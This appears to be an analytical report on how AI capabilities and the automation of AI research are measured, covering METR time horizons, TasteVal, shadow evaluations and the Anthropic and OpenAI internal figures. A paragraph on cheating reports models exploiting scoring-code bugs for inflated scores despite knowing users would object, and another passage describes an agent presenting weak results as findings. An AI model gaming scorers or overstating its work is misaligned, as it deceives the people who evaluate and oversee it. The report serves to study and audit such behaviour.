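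That number is less reliable than the earlier ones because METR has been running out of hard tasks. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, so if a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the data set almost no upper limit on its horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20. In May 2026 METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

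Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's November update added much longer tasks with estimated human times, so the working-week figure depends partly on those estimates.

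Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers were a very small and biased sample. If they were all slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any model's exact score, provided the estimates for the longest tasks are off by the same factor as the rest.

### Optimising code

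On RE-Bench and PaperBench, AI agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark in METR's suite, has seven machine learning engineering problems, and METR's *Research* page lists 71 attempts by human experts as its point of comparison. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published papers, and MLE-bench, a set of 75 past data science competitions, date from the same period. These are now mostly of historical interest. By spring 2026 the best models were almost too capable for METR's whole suite, including RE-Bench, to measure. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, an easier test of rerunning published research from its code and data, rose from about 20% to nearly perfect in fifteen months.

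In Anthropic's own code-optimisation test, Claude went from a threefold to a 52-fold speed-up in under a year. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold, but it gives no figure for what a person could reach in a month. Code that can be made 52 times faster must also have been very inefficient to begin with, so this is an easier test than speeding up code that experts have already spent a year optimising.

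METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) compares AI agents with people by how much each can improve a result on a given budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. In July 2026, METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The agents started from a record set in March, when contributors had already cut the training time to about 86 seconds. From interviews with two prolific contributors and estimates by an AI judge, METR put the cost of having a person make training 1% faster at very roughly $2,500. If an agent finds a 1% gain for $500 and then gets stuck, its horizon is $2,500, because a person with that budget would have caught up.

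The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains were noise and disappeared when METR measured the final code again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though these were modest compared with what people had spent on the contest overall. METR acknowledges that its setup was probably inefficient, with experiments making up most of the cost, and newer models would presumably do better. Still, the result fits the pattern seen in RE-Bench in 2024, where agents found the easy gains early and then stopped improving while people continued to make progress.

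### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure one part of research taste separately from coding, namely how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results when given a fixed problem. They found that Claude Opus 5.5 does this more efficiently than the best of the human experts they recruited.

The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote from scratch and keep secret so that models can't train on them. They published one task that they had decided not to use. In it, the researcher starts with about five billion tokens (fragments of words) of raw web text in nine languages, full of spam and cookie notices. The researcher has to pick 500 million of them to train a small language model, which then has to predict clean text in every language. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, but both languages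 count equally, so the researcher has to experiment to find out whether repeating the same Zulu pages helps the model or wastes tokens.

The model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. The model under test sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from another set that stays hidden.

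The 24 human experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on their field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

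"Efficiency with experimental compute" means how little chip time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Because the experiments run one after another on one chip, the model finishes in half the time on the same hardware, but this doesn't mean a company could do the same research with half as many chips. The model's thinking doesn't count as experimental compute.

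Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models six times on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. They also found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

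There are three reasons to be cautious about the 2.3 figure. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its score is based on the other seven. Each task had about three experts on average, and a larger pool might well have produced a stronger best attempt. The figure also combines a comparison of Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5.0 and a comparison of Opus 5.0 with the experts.

The three-month doubling also disappears when final solutions are judged only on quality, ignoring compute. On that measure, the models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both results can be true, because progress usually slows towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way in the first 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%. A model that is only slightly better might pass the expert's final score at hour 20, and it would count as twice as efficient. That saving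 would matter to a company short of chips, even if the model's solutions were not much better than the expert's.

TasteVal doesn't measure coding, a large part of research, because a fixed agent writes the code. A model that writes terrible code can therefore score well, and a researcher who notices bugs by reading code gets no credit for it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this setup held models back by letting Opus 4.8 do everything itself, and its score barely changed, from 0.84 with the fixed agent to 0.80 without it. Human experts may lose more by never seeing the code. TasteVal also doesn't measure skill at choosing a problem to work on, since every task comes with one.

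Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the final submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, and most of them combined known methods, as the better models' submissions did. A task limited to forty hours on one chip may be a poor test of whether people or models can come up with new ideas.

Experts had better habits in some ways. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

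### Two rejected papers

In TasteVal, the researcher always knows what a better answer looks like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 10 August 2026) tested agents without that help, using "shadow evaluations". In each one, an agent received the central question of a good paper that was not yet public and wrote its own paper. The researchers who had written the original then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

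They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra money for chips and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

According to the logs, the agent proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but it tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. It asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, but its own reviewer never accepted the work. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with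 more than half of the model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The comparison with humans was uneven too, because the original researchers had spent months on their papers. But a shortage of time can't explain why the agent drew conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, especially since it left so much of its budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software and saw nearly all the same failures.

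Newer models have overtaken the ones in the study. Opus 5.5 is almost three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal and might well write a better paper, but the weakness seems to have lasted. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

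Anthropic has tested judgement more directly with TASTE, a benchmark unrelated to TasteVal that consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

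Models did better in a test based on Anthropic's records of real research sessions. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But another Claude judged the suggestions, and the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the improvement between models is more informative than the win over people.

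### Why the tests disagree

TasteVal and the August study both tested Claude Opus 4.8. On TasteVal, its efficiency was 0.84 times that of the best experts, a statistically insignificant difference. In the August study, it wrote two papers that experts rejected. The results therefore can't conflict just because one team used a weaker model, and the two studies also used different tasks.

The length of a task explains less than one might expect about how well AI systems do it. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program, where the original program shows exactly what the new one should do. AI has also helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and the proof assistant Lean could check those proofs. In both kinds of task, the agent doesn't have to decide what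 counts as success.

TasteVal offers some direct evidence on how much a clear goal helps. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and could not see its results. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts did not attempt these versions, so the result doesn't show that they would have beaten the model. Still, having to devise its own measure of progress, as researchers usually do, seems to have made the model roughly half as efficient. The older Opus 4.5, which was already far behind the experts, lost a similar share of its efficiency.

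Easy checking also affects what models learn, because a company can train a model on millions of problems if software can mark the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. So benchmarks with automatic scores tend to test models on the kind of task their training favours.

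Cheating can also inflate AI systems' scores. In June 2025 METR reported that leading models were getting impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When asked, the models showed they knew users would not want this. METR now has people check suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon. In TasteVal, an AI auditor read every run and people confirmed what it flagged. None of the final submissions from the current leading models involved cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit careful task design, which suggests a less careful benchmark would have given these models higher scores for worse work.

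A score can also mislead when nobody has cheated. In a March 2026 test included in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed all the automatic tests and would have rejected about half of them. In the NanoGPT contest, the maintainer's standards would have ruled out about 30% of the best agents' contributions.

The TasteVal result and the August result are therefore compatible. Agents are at or above expert level at searching for a better answer once someone has defined "better", but well below expert level at defining it. Real projects involve both, which is one reason Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents manage much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart implies, based on internal figures from OpenAI and Google.

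## How much of their own research do AI companies hand to AI?

Companies' internal records show how much work staff give to AI, which capability benchmarks don't measure. At Anthropic, Claude writes nearly all the code and leads about a quarter of the research work. At OpenAI, agents run for several times as many hours as the researchers work. People at both companies still set the research directions. Almost all these figures come from the companies themselves, and several rely on judgments made by one of the company's own models.

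### Claude's share of the code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic put the share at more than 80% in May 2026. By November it was more than 90%, according to a company figure quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

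Anthropic's engineers also produce more code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines doesn't measure quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic was unlikely to have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

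An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog made a similar point. Its guess was that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Models have improved a lot since then, but the objection to using AI's share of code as a measure still applies.

### Anthropic's automation index

Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index, meant to measure how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

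The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company does each kind of task and how much of it AI handles. A separate Claude judge assigned the automation levels.

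By this method, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it did at least large chunks under close direction (level 3 or higher). Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* points out that the larger figure includes the smaller one, so roughly two thirds of the work was at level 3. None of the work was at level 5.

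Some of the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from how the scale works. If agents were already close to level 4 on many kinds of task, a modest improvement could bring all of those tasks to level 4 at about the same time.

The index also relies on Claude to grade its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The choice of records could also be a problem, because a researcher who drops a bad idea on the walk home leaves no trace in Slack, and AI does the least of that kind of work. The index may therefore overstate Claude's share, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

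In August, Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that an Anthropic study of its own workforce found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 includes waiting agents, far fewer are working at any given moment.

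The same study found that agents overtook staff in total hours worked in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. People were also spending more of their effort managing agents, as setting up, directing and supervising them rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

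OpenAI reports effort rather than automation levels. Its main unit is the agent-workday, or eight hours of one agent running. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's September post announcing its "research intern". The figure was 5.7 in the company's November update. By mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

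An agent may do a day's human work in an hour, or spend a night on something a person would have abandoned after ten minutes, so 5.7 agent-workdays are not equivalent to 5.7 extra researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise treats the August figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not of how many people they could replace. "Researcher" here also covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

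Spending has grown even faster than hours. The table combines OpenAI's figures with the September amounts in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The spending figures use the list prices an outside customer would pay, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

| Agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
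|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median quadrupled between August and October while agent-workdays didn't quite double, possibly because newer models cost more per hour to run. Growth figures that go further back are larger but less meaningful. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August, but that employee was barely using agents in December.

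OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that staff value the agents highly.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents complete the tasks researchers give them, since hours and dollars measure only what goes into research. For the September post, an AI classifier read the sessions and judged the outcomes. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Excluding them probably raises the agents' success rates, because agents tend to do worst on work without a clear outcome.

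In November OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Researchers might give harder problems to better agents, which would understate the improvement, or learn which tasks to keep from them, which would overstate it.

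Success varies enormously with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Writing research and infrastructure code is the largest use of agents at OpenAI, so people evidently find them helpful for it even when the agents can't finish the job alone. But TechRadar also notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

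OpenAI says its research intern can do some tasks that take a few days, but a month after the announcement, the company's agents still failed to finish about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The intern sometimes succeeds at such work, often with help.

One piece of evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

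### Who has the ideas

High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this doesn't show how much of the planning they do. A major decision can be as short as "Drop this and try the other dataset", while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it.

The interviews in OpenAI's November report are better evidence. Staff said people still came up with most of the key ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, credited people with all the main ideas. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, some staff had worked out parts of the design with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff may be inclined to credit themselves,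 but their accounts fit the benchmarks, on which models are much better at running experiments than at deciding what is worth investigating.

### Google and the rest

Google's best-known figure comes from its parent company, Alphabet, which reports that AI generates 50% of Google's new code (cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The figure covers all of Google, including products that have little to do with building models, so it is a weak guide to what happens inside Google DeepMind. The gains from AlphaEvolve, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, are more relevant, but they are individual successes and don't measure how much of the research AI does.

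Elon Musk has said that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next, but this is a slogan that could be true of almost any company whose engineers use their own chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues take their figures on how much work AI does from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their comparison doesn't include Meta or Chinese developers such as Zhipu, but that isn't evidence that those companies automate less.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

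The success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish can be used to track each company over time, but not to rank them. Anthropic reported in May that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended problems. A Claude judge counted a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI's October figure was 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used its own tasks and sorted them by length rather than by how open-ended they were. Both companies use Epoch AI's list of research tasks, but OpenAI publishes success rates for it and Anthropic publishes automation levels.

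Some of the measures are also close to their maximum. Once AI writes more than 90% of the code, that share can rise by less than ten points, however much more capable the models become. Agent hours, by contrast, can grow almost without limit. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI resolved with around 10,000 coordinated agents over 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 110,000 eight-hour workdays on one problem. A few such projects could multiply a company's ratio of agent to human work even if most of its researchers worked the same way as before.

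A company-wide average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Two companies, each with four equally large lines of research, could both report that AI leads 25% of their research, even if AI leads a quarter of the tasks in every line at the first company, and every task in one line but none in the others at the second. In that one line, agents would choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results, while people only supervised and approved. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every step. They also want to know how much compute agents can use for experiments without asking for approval.

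### Better measures

Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of metrics in March 2026, before most of these disclosures. They don't think any one metric is enough, so they chose metrics that could make up for one another's weaknesses.

One is capital's share of research spending:

capital share = spending on capital, such as chips ÷ (spending on capital + spending on staff)

A company that spends $60 million a year on research compute and $40 million on researchers has a capital share of 60%. If it hands more work to agents and its compute spending rises to $160 million with the same staff, the share rises to 80%. OpenAI's figures suggest this effect could be large. At list prices, the median researcher's agents would cost $2,400 a day, or about $550,000 over 230 working days, which is as much as a very good salary.

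The capital share would also rise if the company merely bought more chips for a bigger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how many researchers companies employ and how they divide their compute between uses. If spending on agents rises while headcount falls, automation is a more likely explanation than a bigger training run.

Another of their metrics is how researchers spend their time. If AI is taking over the coding, people should be spending fewer hours on it and more on choosing experiments and checking results. This metric is harder to inflate by generating lots of code, but it takes more work to collect, and staff may not like having their hours tracked. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups could build the time-tracking software. Anthropic's finding that people spend more of their sessions managing agents is a step toward tracking this, as is OpenAI's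 count of documented workweeks, which rose 77% for safety and alignment between January and September, partly because of new hires.

Companies may refuse to publish some of these figures because they would help competitors. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the most sensitive ones, including the capital share and the division of compute, to governments confidentially, perhaps for release as industry-wide totals. Anthropic has voluntarily published one such figure. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work, which it considers a conservative estimate.

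Outside checks have been difficult so far. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment was also supposed to verify how much compute goes to safety, but that check was dropped midway.

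## Has AI already made AI progress faster?

AI has probably already made AI progress faster at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and its best guess is that AI caused most of the change. But the estimate is based on benchmark scores and varies a good deal with the choice of method, and Anthropic has kept much of the supporting evidence private.

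### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model usage, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

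METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Its list of the data it saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, lines of code and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models. METR still called its access to internal data unprecedented.

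By Mowshowitz's account, the team had not expected to find much acceleration. That was reasonable, because improvements tend to get harder to find and a lot of past progress came from adding compute at a steady rate. Overall progress could speed up sharply only if something else grew a lot.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can show a change in the pace of AI progress over several years, because models soon get nearly full marks. Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which METR used.

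The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for ability (C). Each benchmark gets one for difficulty (D) and another for how sharply scores rise with ability (a). The expected score is then:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A computer searches for the numbers that best fit all the known scores at once. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should get 50%, one at 150 should get 73% and one at 160 should get 88%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

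The units are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, but whether ten points near the top represent as much real progress as ten points lower down depends partly on how the scale was built. Scores near the top are also the least certain, because the best models fail too few tasks to be measured precisely. METR's longest time horizons have the same problem, and Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly do too.

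### How much faster

METR found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the 1.4 could be the misleading number.

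Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend.

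METR's overall judgement is less precise than the 1.9 estimate. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists reasons it could be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI has at times understated how much models' real-world impact was growing.

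The restriction to well-specified tasks is the most important limitation for judging AI progress in general. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than Naam's extrapolation of METR's time-horizon chart predicted. This doesn't contradict METR, because growth can be slower than forecast and still be faster than last year, and OpenAI is a different company from Anthropic. But Anthropic's models could be gaining benchmark points twice as fast as before while their usefulness on messy work improves by much less.

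### Is AI the cause?

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's internal compute figures for many parts of training. Compute had also been growing throughout the earlier period, so it could explain the change of pace only if it had started growing faster.

The remaining factor is better research, which people can produce without AI's help. The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, which found that the top score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, from October 2024. Coding agents could not have caused this, since Anthropic only previewed Claude Code in February 2025. Around the time of the change, companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and training them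 heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI later found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though it couldn't determine the exact rate.

So one change of technique had already almost doubled the pace. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it includes most of this earlier speed-up, and the new doubling is in addition to it. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than halfway through the baseline period. The "earlier rate" therefore mixes slower progress from before the switch to reasoning models with faster progress after it, and some of the 1.9-fold speed-up may reflect that switch.

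METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. On the simplest reading, AI supplied four-fifths of a 90% rise in pace, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds things up by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

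Anthropic had reached a similar figure by itself. Its August risk report, as quoted by Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That compares the current pace with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 compares it with an earlier period. Anthropic was less confident in the claim than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, as Benzinga (2026) reported at the time. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above. METR worked out 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes up what this meant for the company's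 own warning threshold.)

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and the company could remove anything that was not already public. Its cuts included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version. Readers therefore mostly have to take the 80% figure on trust, although they can still dispute the 1.9.

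The missing evidence might not settle the matter even if it were released. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR criticised the redactions despite having an incentive to be polite. It acknowledges that such criticism could lead companies to deny it access in future.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and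 would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

The argument has some force, since a method for speeding up AI research would be useful to rivals. It also suited Anthropic, which was preparing for its stock market debut. But a regulator or a second evaluator could read the full report without any competitor seeing it, so the argument justifies withholding the evidence from the public, but not from everyone outside the company.

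### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

METR also collected informal Slack polls and interviews from Anthropic staff. Those using the best internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the researchers are 12 times as productive, it seems odd that the models improve only twice as fast.

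Part of the answer is Amdahl's law, the rule about bottlenecks. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour project go ten times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 9, the other 10 stay the same, and the project takes 19 hours. That is about 5.3 times faster overall, but the part AI can't help with now takes more than half of the time, up from a tenth. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than ten times faster, because those 10 hours would remain.

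The law can also be used to check the polls. For someone to be 12 times as productive, the work that AI doesn't speed up can take at most a twelfth of their original hours, or 3 hours 20 minutes of a 40-hour week. That has to cover all their meetings, discussions about what to try next, and any reading they don't want to delegate. Some engineers may work like this, but it is hard to believe that the average researcher does.

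Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer measures output, not speed. Suppose coding used to be half of the job. If each piece of research still needed the same mix of code and other work, and the other work went no faster, then even instant coding could only double the amount of research, and with it the amount of code. Code went up eightfold, so the mix must have changed. Either the extra code does useful work that people used to do in other ways, or a lot of it isn't worth much.

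METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) takes mostly the first view. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics in which code and other work can partly stand in for each other, and in which each is half of the job:

research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and the same amount of everything else, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes if the two kinds of work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for several complications, is about 2.5. It excludes any help that AI gives with reading, planning or writing, so the true gain could be higher.

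Kwa's model assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. But AI code tends to be longer, and in an earlier METR trial developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Nate Rush, also at METR, commented on a draft that the argument no longer holds if AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has almost no value. On those numbers, Anthropic's engineers produce about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the same formula gives a gain of 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude had checked the maths but no human besides Kwa had.

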